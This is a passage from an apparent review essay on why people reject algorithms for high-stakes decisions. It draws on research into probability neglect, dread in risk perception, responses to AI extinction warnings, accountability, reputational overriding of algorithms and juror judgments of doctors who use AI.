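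In the largest of the experiments on side effects, with 96 students, expected value best described the choices of 73% when money was at stake and only 20% when side effects were. Minimax best described 21% with money and 76% with side effects. The researchers also hid the numbers behind boxes that students had to click to see them. Students looked at probabilities and outcomes equally often for money, but for side effects they looked at outcomes 4.46 times per problem and at probabilities 4.00 times.

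"Neglect" is a little too strong, since students still looked up the odds about four times per problem. The classification by strategy is also less clear-cut than it looks. When Pachur and colleagues pooled each experiment's choices and tested a more flexible model, in which people use probabilities but distort them, it described the side-effect choices about as well as minimax did. Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve feelings, is that 15% of a fever is harder to make sense of than 15% of 20 francs.

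### What happens to a ten-point advantage

The prices from Rottenstreich and Hsee give a rough idea of how much a better success rate might be worth to someone. Switching from the expert to the program reduces the chance of failure from 40% to 30%. If prices rise in a straight line between the two ends of the table, that reduction is worth about $1.73 when $20 is at risk and about 31 cents when the threat is a shock. Both figures are probably too high, because people tend to react most to changes near 0% and 100% and least to changes in the middle.

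Now suppose the person would pay a dollar in either case to have a human do the job, because a human is more familiar or because leaving the matter to a machine feels wrong. That person should choose the program when money is at risk, because its better odds are worth $1.73 to them, and the human when the threat is a shock, because the better odds are then worth only $0.31.

However, this arithmetic leaves out the size of the harm. If the threat were a hundred times worse and people would pay $700 and $1,000 to avoid it, ten points would be worth about $31, and the dollar for a human would no longer matter. So flattened odds can make people reject algorithms more at higher stakes only if people also place more value on having a human, or if they stop weighing the odds altogether.

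People who use minimax choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. A missed tumour is equally dangerous whether a program or a doctor misses it, so the worst outcome is the same for both. Minimax then gives no reason to prefer either, and people have to choose on some other basis or at random.

### A threatened loss of €3

The same German laboratory, at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences, ran an experiment that comes closer to testing feelings, because students could lose money they had just earned. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) had 200 students complete 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then faced an investment that could lose them €3 of it. They could leave the decision to a robo-advisor with a 30% chance of loss or to a human capital-market expert with a 40% chance.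 The other half received €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance through the robo-advisor and 60% through the expert.

In both groups, everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, and the average was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert. Of the students facing a loss, 23% chose the expert, compared with 9% of those facing a gain (p = 0.007), a difference of 14 percentage points with a plausible range of about 4 to 24. The researchers had expected the fear of loss to push students towards the better option. A taste for gambling can't explain the result, because both options lead to the same two amounts and the algorithm makes the larger one more likely.

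Bizer and colleagues suggest that the experiment in effect raised the stakes, because a loss feels more serious than a missed gain of the same size. That is plausible, and the design improves on the earlier experiments because the money was real and both groups did the same task. But wording the choice as a loss also changed the numbers that students compared, from 70 and 60 to 30 and 40. The researchers also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which presenting a decision as a gain or a loss changed people's trust in human advice but not in a computer's. The Ostfalia effect was also modest. Even students who faced a loss chose the expert less often than students in the 2023 experiment who read about weather forecasts, recipes and dating (29%).

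None of the three Ostfalia experiments measured emotion. To show that emotion leads people to reject algorithms when the stakes are higher, an experiment would need to vary the stakes, measure fear before the choice, and find that the increase in fear explains the change in choices. The 2023 experiment asked students how serious a failure would be, but a person can judge something serious without feeling afraid. The role of emotion is therefore inferred from studies of other decisions. The pooled studies are consistent with it, since people's feelings about AI were more negative than their judgments of its competence. Renier and colleagues' experiment on botched job and mortgage applications gives it less support, because severe consequences upset people more but did not make them any harsher towards the algorithm than towards the human.

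### Why the human benefits

Fear of a bad outcome is the same whoever might cause it, so it doesn't explain why people who lose sight of the odds would turn to the human. They may not favour the human at all. Most students choose the program when little is at stake, so if fear leads some of them to ignore the odds and pick at random, the expert's share will rise towards half. It was 49.3% in the grave scenarios of the 2023 experiment. In the experiment about a company facing ruin, about four students in ten choosing at random would produce the rise from 17% to 31%. In the loss experiment, about a third doing so would produce the rise from 9% to 23%.

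These calculations show only that random choice is enough to produce the results, and a mild preference for humans would fit them just as well. The program had the better odds in all three Ostfalia experiments. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the human a 70% success rate and the program 60%. Higher stakes should lead more people to choose the program if they are ignoring the odds and choosing at random, but not if they prefer a human when the stakes are high.

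There is independent evidence that people prefer humans for some grave decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray report nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making these decisions, and the objection was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. On this view, a moral decision requires a mind that can understand suffering, so a high success rate is not enough. A machine's competence may even strengthen the objection. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a model of stereotypes in which people fear those who seem capable but cold, with killer robots as an example.

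Bigman and Gray tested whether people would object less if the machine only gave advice, seemed more able to feel, or seemed more expert. Some of these remedies showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. It persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, which suggests that people were not simply reacting to an imagined disaster. The link between the objection and beliefs about machine minds is statistical, and some people may rate a machine's mind lower because they already dislike having a machine as judge. The studies also predate conversational AI systems that can discuss a moral problem at length, and people may see those systems differently.

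Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. They trace this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is unusual about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the care seemed personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the resistance went away.

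However, this resistance doesn't usually outweigh a better success rate. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the AI was equally good. When they knew the AI was better, they clearly preferred it. Longoni and colleagues replied, in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. So people can weigh accuracy against their dislike of a machine, even for medical decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of probability neglect. They may still give accuracy too little weight, since in three of the original studies, differences in performance between providers had less effect on people's choices when AI was involved.

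Neither explanation fits the German results well. Uniqueness neglect disappears when people choose for others, yet 46% of the students deciding on behalf of patients with MRI scans chose the human expert. Moral objections could apply to scans and criminal files, but hardly to a robo-advisor handling €3 of a student's own money. Familiarity may better explain that case. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which anxiety made people prefer options with low risk and low reward, so students who were afraid of losing their money may have chosen the human adviser because it felt safer. Bizer and colleagues could have tested this with a single question before the choice, but they did not ask the students which option felt safer.

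## Dread, and whether it tracks catastrophic risk

In risk research, dread is a cluster of judgments that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and imposed on people. People dread nuclear reactors but not bicycles. Public distrust can protect people from the gravest uses of AI only if their alarm grows with the size of the disaster a technology could cause. Half a century of research suggests that alarm depends heavily on how a disaster would happen and only weakly on how many people it would kill.

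### How researchers measure dread

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants also rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales, including whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people have learned to live with it or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". This approach, the psychometric paradigm, uses questionnaires to measure perceived risk and looks for the features of a hazard that explain it.

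The nine scales overlap, since hazards that science understands poorly also tend to be new. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Each scale's loading on a factor runs from −1 to 1 and works like a correlation. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013 and set the old and new loadings side by side. In the table, a high loading means that hazards with the feature score high on the factor (the signs for "new" and "uncontrollable" are reversed so this holds for every row).

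| Feature of the hazard | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Delayed in its effects | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
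| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Two factors explained 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. But the 1978 "dread" factor was mostly about fatality, and gut dread loaded slightly more on the other factor. The familiar version of the two factors came from later studies with more hazards, which Slovic reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987). Its dread factor covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, gut dread and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Its unknown factor covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood.

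Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk judgments followed estimates of yearly deaths instead. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but they meant something broader by "risk".

In the 1970s, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. In 2013 it was still rated the most dreaded of the 30 hazards (5.28 out of 7) and the least controllable, but it had dropped to tenth on the unknown factor. Some of the dread may come from the name. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people were more supportive when they saw only the calculated risks and didn't know the technology was nuclear. This resembles the experiments in which people react to the label "algorithm",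 although a magazine's short summary is weak evidence.

### Limits of the two-factor model

Both studies analysed average ratings, so the factors describe how the 30 hazards differ on average. An individual's ratings may follow a different pattern, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaging probably makes people look more consistent than they are. They also treat the changes since 1978 as rough because both samples were small.

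In the 2013 data, dread and the unknown factor together explained about 60% of the variation in judged risk. Judged risk rose with dread but fell as hazards became more unknown, so the highest scores went to well-understood dangers such as handguns and smoking. Popular accounts are simpler. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, says people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one model, neither gut dread nor fatality was a significant predictor, and controllable hazards came out as riskier than uncontrollable ones. The scales overlap so much that estimates for single scales are fragile, but the result is a reason not to treat the two-factor model as a law.

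*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed three surveys of Americans' views of four newer hazards, COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophic impact, gut dread and fatality always grouped together, as did ratings of how unknown the hazard was to the public and to scientists. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four hazards. People may therefore object to losing control over a decision to AI even when they do not expect a catastrophe.

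### Why a small accident can have large effects

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it imposed large costs on the whole industry. Slovic explains this by the accident's signal potential, the degree to which people take an accident as news about how likely and how serious future accidents are. A train crash can kill dozens of people and change few opinions, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. A small leak from a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that the people in charge do not understand what they are running. Signal potential is therefore highest for hazards that score high on both dread and the unknown.

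Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents*, used this idea to criticise a formula that some analysts had proposed for regulators. The formula sets the social cost of an accident with N deaths at N^α. If α is above 1, one large accident counts as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α = 1.2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 251, while 100 accidents that each kill one person count as 100 in total. Slovic and colleagues argued that no function of N is good enough, because the harm also depends on what people conclude from the accident.

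Treating an accident as a signal can be sensible. If a system has a short record, one failure is strong evidence about its failure rate. Another car crash adds almost no evidence about how dangerous cars are. But people usually learn of accidents through others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects. They argue that news media, interest groups and institutions strengthen some signals and weaken others, so the size of the reaction can be a poor measure of what the accident revealed.

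Something similar may happen on a small scale when people watch an algorithm fail. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments may have judged a model's errors more harshly than their own because they saw the model's errors as signs of a general defect. The experiments did not test that explanation, and ranking airline traffic involved no outcome that people would dread.

### Where AI falls

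By these definitions, an AI system that escaped human control would score near the extreme on almost every scale, because it would be new, poorly understood and uncontrollable, people would be exposed to it involuntarily, and it could kill huge numbers of them. A spelling checker would score near the other end, so a single position for "AI" on these scales would mean little.

Direct evidence on dread of AI is scarce. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) both apply the psychometric approach to AI, but they concentrate on overall risk, benefit and value. Such ratings can show whether people think an application is worth having, but not whether they find it uncontrollable or catastrophic.

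A German survey comes closer. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, separate threat from fear. Threat is a judgment that something could harm you. Fear is the emotion that may follow if the harm seems serious and you see no way to cope with it. They randomly assigned 891 people to think about AI in lending, hiring or medicine, and asked how threatening it would be for AI to perform four functions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the three questions on each function gives:

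| What the AI does | Medicine | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises (e.g. detects a disease) | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Predicts | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Recommends | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Decides | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In all three fields (medicine, hiring and lending), people found AI most threatening when it made decisions. Kieslich and colleagues suggest loss of human autonomy as the reason, though they did not test it. How threatened people felt did not follow the severity of a possible mistake. A wrong treatment can kill, yet people found AI in medicine less threatening than AI in hiring, whatever function it performed. They may have thought that AI is good at medicine, or that a rejected job applicant has less chance of a fair hearing. The sample was not representative (82% held Germany's highest school certificate), and the survey dates from autumn 2019, before most people had used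 a chatbot.

Perceived threat was linked to fear, but only loosely. For each function, a one-point rise in threat went with about 0.19 points more fear, which Kieslich and colleagues call a small effect. The four effects add up, however, so someone who rated all four functions a point higher would report roughly three-quarters of a point more fear. Both measures come from one questionnaire, so they can't prove that seeing AI as a threat causes fear. The results do show that finding many people who see AI as a threat doesn't establish that many people are afraid.

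### Does dread grow with the number of deaths?

Psychometric scales cannot show whether dread tracks risk for the largest disasters. On the catastrophe scale, respondents rate only whether a hazard kills people one at a time or many at once. In 2013, commercial aviation scored 6.00 out of 7 and nuclear power 5.97. A plane crash typically kills a few hundred people at most, so its score left almost no room above it for an event that could kill a billion.

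Among familiar hazards, dread depends more on the manner of death than on the number of deaths. Nieman Reports contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people but one at a time and in different places. The 2013 ratings show the same pattern. Participants judged smoking much riskier than commercial aviation (56 against 34 on an open-ended scale) but dreaded it much less (2.69 against 4.49). They thought railway accidents could kill many people at once (5.08) but hardly dreaded them (2.47). Surgery was the second most dreaded of the 30 hazards (4.58), though participants gave it a low rating for catastrophic potential (2.28). Across all 30, dread and catastrophic potential correlated at 0.68, so catastrophic potential accounts for a little under half of the variation in dread.

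Slovic uses "psychic numbing" for people's weak response to growing numbers of deaths. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term for the way survivors and rescuers in Hiroshima shut down emotionally. In the N^α formula, numbing means that α is below 1. If α were 0.5, a disaster that killed 100 times as many people would feel only ten times as bad.

In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000 a year, the median was 100,000. The first answer implies a value of about $1,100 per life and the second $100. People seemed to be influenced by the share of victims saved, but that doesn't fully explain their answers, because saving the same 60% of victims of the larger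 disease would have meant 174,000 lives.

In other experiments, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to help one named, hungry girl as to help millions of people described only by statistics. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced what people gave.

These experiments measure compassion for strangers, but dread is partly fear for oneself, and a disaster that threatened everyone would threaten the person answering the question. It is therefore uncertain how far numbing applies to AI catastrophes. Still, numbing makes it unlikely that a warning about a billion deaths would frighten people even several times as much as a warning about a million.

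### Why extinction warnings mobilise few people

Human extinction has every feature of dread at its maximum, yet Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of it have mobilised few people. They cite polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when people in five countries ranked problems by importance, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk in 2023.

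Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from general psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death and play down messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI progress feel unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

None of the three comes from an experiment on AI warnings, and the evidence for avoidance of death is the weakest. Many Labs 4, a replication project across many laboratories, failed to reproduce a well-known effect of thinking about death on people's defence of their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues also give a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which was full of death from nuclear war and still raised public concern. They attribute this to familiarity, since audiences had seen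 pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If so, the lack of a precedent for AI takeover may matter more than the fear of death. It would also explain why people don't react to extinction as they did to the electric shock in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, which was easy to imagine and seemed almost as bad at a 1% chance as at certainty.

In October 2025, the researchers also tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They repeatedly showed people four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and those about existential risk came last. Both themes concern mass death, so the gap between them again suggests that a concrete danger has more effect than an abstract one.

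The test has several weaknesses. It ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that extinction messages have no effect, only that others were more compelling. It didn't measure whether the messages led people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. With only three messages per theme, a single badly received line pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations that want to know how to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out what works but also a strategy to defend.

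### Whether warnings crowd out other concerns

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings frighten people too much. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss the harms AI does today. If people can only worry so much, fear of a future catastrophe could make them worry less about biased algorithms and lost jobs.

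In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. In every condition, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the public debate about present and future risks shouldn't be "either-or".

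For individuals, this is strong evidence against the distraction argument, because the samples were large and the researchers fixed their predictions in advance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the argument could still hold for institutions. Research money, expert attention and legislative time are limited in ways that concern reported on a questionnaire is not. The experiments also measured what people said after reading headlines, and the headlines' effect may fade within days.

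The results help explain the weak mobilisation. Warnings raise concern about catastrophe, but from a lower level than concern about present harms, and a modest rise may not be enough to make anyone act. If concern followed the number of possible deaths, people would worry most about extinction. They may be discounting it because they think it improbable, which is reasonable up to a point. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the probability has to be very small before a biased hiring program becomes the greater worry by expected deaths.

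### Dangers that don't feel dreadful

People readily dread a technology that takes control away from them, could kill many people at once, and has results they can picture. An AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons meets all three conditions. People can picture the result because of Hiroshima, and the German survey suggests they would object most to the system's power to decide. Dread is probably a useful warning in this case, even though people would dread a system that could destroy one city about as much as one that could destroy a hundred.

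An AI system that makes dangerous biology easier would cause much less alarm. It might look like a research tool that predicts how a virus will behave or recommends an experiment, and the survey's participants found AI in medicine least threatening when it recognised, predicted or recommended. Kieslich and colleagues did not ask about engineered viruses, and people might answer differently if asked about them. But few people would think unprompted of using the tool to engineer a virus, since it makes no decisions and its ordinary purpose is to cure disease.

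The same gap could hide risk in weapons systems. In medicine, changing an AI's role from "recommends" to "decides" raised its threat rating from 2.4 to 3.8. An AI system that officially only recommends a strike would seem much safer than one that orders it, but if officers under time pressure nearly always accept the recommendation, the two systems are almost equally dangerous.

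## Blame and accountability

No one asked the students in the German experiments why they had picked the expert. A doctor, judge or army officer who makes a grave decision often has to explain it afterwards to a superior, a court or a bereaved family. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to others who can reward or punish you for it. It can change how people treat algorithms at high stakes even if they don't fear the outcome, because they may choose whatever will be easiest to defend if things go wrong.

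Suppose a manager who cares only about avoiding blame can use a program that fails 30% of the time or an expert who fails 40% of the time. Her expected blame for each option is its failure rate times the blame she would get for a failure. The expert is therefore the safer choice for her only if people would blame her less than three-quarters as much for the expert's failure as for the program's. Higher stakes increase both kinds of blame. If they do so in proportion, the comparison doesn't change, but for managers who also care about accuracy, cost and time, blame now matters more relative to those concerns. Higher stakes should therefore push accountable people further toward whichever option their audience already favors. This is an inference, and experiments on blame have tested only parts of it.

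### Which kinds of accountability help

Having to justify a decision sometimes makes people think better. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or has no effect. People think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants an accurate answer, and cares more about how the decision was made than how it turned out. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

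When people must justify their views, the easiest way to protect themselves depends on who the audience is and whether they have already taken a position. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four controversial issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant. Some of this second group were told that their partner was liberal or conservative, and the rest were told nothing about the partner's politics. People who knew their partner's politics moved their stated opinions towards the partner's. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought through the objections on several sides. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort justifying it.

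A doctor with a diagnostic program is in a similar position. It is easier for her to ignore the program if she knows that the head of her department distrusts software, and easier to follow it if the head of department bought it. If she has already overruled the program, she has a motive to find fault with it. She has the strongest reason to ask whether the program is likely to be right when she doesn't know the views of the person reviewing her decision and hasn't yet made up her mind.

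*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found this pull towards the audience among professionals. When held accountable, research staff gave formal evidence more weight and creative staff gave it less, which suggests that each group leaned towards what its colleagues respect. However, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments and reports many good effects on individual decisions, though it warns that laboratory findings don't always carry over to public administration. Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which accountable regulators recalled evidence more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last.

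Accountability can also cause delay when lives are at stake. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug should be on the American market. People were especially unwilling to accept its risks when it was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. If the unsold drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also more likely to postpone the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, but this did not prevent the delay.

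Tetlock and Boettger attribute this partly to fear of blame, because approving a new drug imposes losses on identifiable people. A new medical algorithm resembles a drug not yet on the market. Patients it misdiagnoses can point to the decision to use it, but if it isn't adopted, the patients it would have saved will probably never know. An algorithm already in routine use has the advantage of being the status quo. Tetlock and Boettger hesitate to call such caution irrational, since some ethical views hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

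Accountability may also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on weak evidence, one demands strong evidence and one falls in between. If their bosses punish missed weapons programmes and forgive false alarms, all three will start to raise the alarm on weaker evidence. They will miss fewer programmes and raise more false alarms, but they won't be any better at telling which countries are building weapons. An operator who works with an AI under the same penalties has reason to follow its alarms and doubt its all-clears, so fear of blame could produce both trust and distrust in the same system.

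### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

A worker may also reject an algorithm's advice to protect his reputation. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, presents a mathematical model in which perfectly rational people do this. A worker must predict which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. He is either high-skill or low-skill, with equal probability, and he knows which, but his manager does not. He receives a private signal about the outcome, which is correct with probability v_H if he is high-skill and v_L if he is low-skill. He and his manager both see an algorithm's forecast, which is correct with probability α. The algorithm is better than the low-skill worker and worse than the high-skill one:

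v_L < α < v_H

The worker announces a forecast, everyone learns the outcome, and the manager revises her estimate of how likely he is to be highly skilled. He wants that estimate to be as high as possible because his future pay depends on it.

Without the algorithm, a worker does best by reporting his signal honestly, since being right is the only way to look skilled. With the algorithm, forecasts would be most accurate if high-skill workers reported their own signals and low-skill workers repeated the algorithm's forecast. But if only high-skill workers ever contradicted the algorithm, contradicting it would prove a worker's skill even when he turned out to be wrong, so low-skill workers would start contradicting it too.

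The model settles at a point where low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only a fraction γ of disagreements. At that point, following it and overriding it are equally good for their reputation. Weitzner gives an example with v_L = 0.55, α = 0.60 and v_H = 0.62. When a low-skill worker's signal conflicts with the algorithm's forecast, the probability that his own signal is right is

(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) = 0.22 / 0.49 ≈ 45%

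He would be right more often (55%) if he followed the algorithm. But γ works out at 0.0148, so he overrides it in more than 98 of every 100 disagreements. The model's equations give the manager's estimate of the chance that he is high-skill in each case:

| In a disagreement, the worker | Estimate if he is right | Estimate if he is wrong | Average he can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm | 52.7% | 45.3% | 49.4% |
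| Overrides the algorithm | 53.4% | 46.2% | 49.4% |

Overriding the algorithm makes a forecaster look slightly better whether he turns out right or wrong, which makes up for the greater chance of being wrong. But it makes the firm's forecasts less accurate. They are correct 58.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone and 61% if everyone used it efficiently. The firm would do almost exactly as well with no algorithm at all.

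The size of the loss depends heavily on how accurate the algorithm and the workers are. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, low-skill workers 55% and high-skill workers 85%, the same equations imply that low-skill workers follow the algorithm in about a quarter of disagreements. Forecasts are then correct about 72% of the time, which is better than the algorithm alone but below the 77.5% possible with efficient use.

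Weitzner cites evidence that fits the model. In one study of American bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In another, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Neither result shows that people override algorithms to protect their reputations, and Weitzner accepts that some judges may have been mistaken. The model depends on some humans being better than the algorithm. Where an AI beats every specialist, overriding it is no longer a sign of skill, so this motive should weaken as AI improves.

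The model has no variable for the stakes. Weitzner says only that the decisions must be consequential enough and not too frequent, because otherwise the firm would quickly learn how skilled the worker is. Anything further is inference, but putting more reputation at stake does not lead to more overriding in the model. If a good reputation becomes ten times as valuable, both options in the table also become ten times as valuable, so the worker overrides as often as before.

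The stakes matter only if the worker cares about something besides his reputation. Suppose he maximises

r × (perceived skill) + h × (chance of being right)

where r is how much he values his reputation and h is how much he minds a wrong result. In Weitzner's example, overriding lowers a low-skill worker's chance of being right by about ten percentage points, so he follows the algorithm more often as h grows relative to r. A grave decision raises both. A surgeon cares more about a patient's life than about a minor scar, but she also knows that colleagues will discuss a death. If scrutiny grows faster than her concern for the patient, higher stakes will make her override more, and if it grows more slowly they will make her override less.

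How often people make a decision may matter more than how serious it is. A weather forecaster builds a record within months that shows his skill. An officer who judges whether a missile warning is real may face only one serious case in a career, if any, so his superiors can judge him only by how he handles it. The model's inefficiency is greatest under these conditions, which are common in catastrophic-risk domains.

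### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Unlike Weitzner's manager, who judges a worker's skill, jurors judge whether he was at fault, and they may be readier to forgive someone who followed an algorithm's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, people held the doctor less liable if he had accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment did not similarly reduce how liable people held him.

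A doctor who departs from standard care normally has more to explain, so the AI's recommendation seems to have made up for the departure. Tobia and colleagues conclude that tort law is unlikely to deter doctors from using medical AI and may even encourage them. But Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

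Two later experiments concern radiologists who missed a brain bleed. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that mock jurors sided with the injured patient half of the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and notably more often when the AI had found it. The researchers told some jurors the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that in fact show a problem. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from a half to a third. Knowing the error rate helped the radiologist, perhaps because it showed jurors that such bleeds are easy to miss, though a known error rate can also make people doubt an algorithm.

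Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describe the second experiment, in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the warning. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alert, compared with 53% if he had read it by himself first and again after the alert. The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions, so jurors were probably judging how diligent he seemed.

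In both experiments the radiologist's mistake was a missed bleed. Seeing a bleed that isn't there can also do harm, because a stroke patient may not get a drug that could have prevented disability. If mistakes of this second kind rarely reach court, a radiologist who fears being sued has reason to accept every AI alarm, including the false ones.

Mock jurors read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions and then argue with one another. Most disputes also never reach a jury. The results still matter because doctors act on what they expect juries to do. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) adds that liability probably also influences the hospitals that install AI tools and the developers who build them, whose own liability is now a subject of proposed legislation.

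### Handing over the unpleasant decisions

If people use machines to escape blame, they should be most willing to hand over decisions that will hurt someone. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students, most of them German. Participants imagined managing software engineers and had to predict the future performance of ten employees. Half learned that the company would promote the best, and the other half learned that it would dismiss the worst. All participants could let an algorithm make the predictions instead.

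Of those dealing with dismissals, 25% handed the task over, compared with 21% of those dealing with promotions. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The plausible range runs from about 5 points lower for dismissals to 14 points higher, the expected direction. The estimate changed direction when Maasland and Weißmüller accounted for participants' confidence in the two kinds of forecast. Watching the algorithm in ten practice rounds had a clearer effect, cutting the share who used it from 30% to 15%, although its errors were about the same size as human ones.

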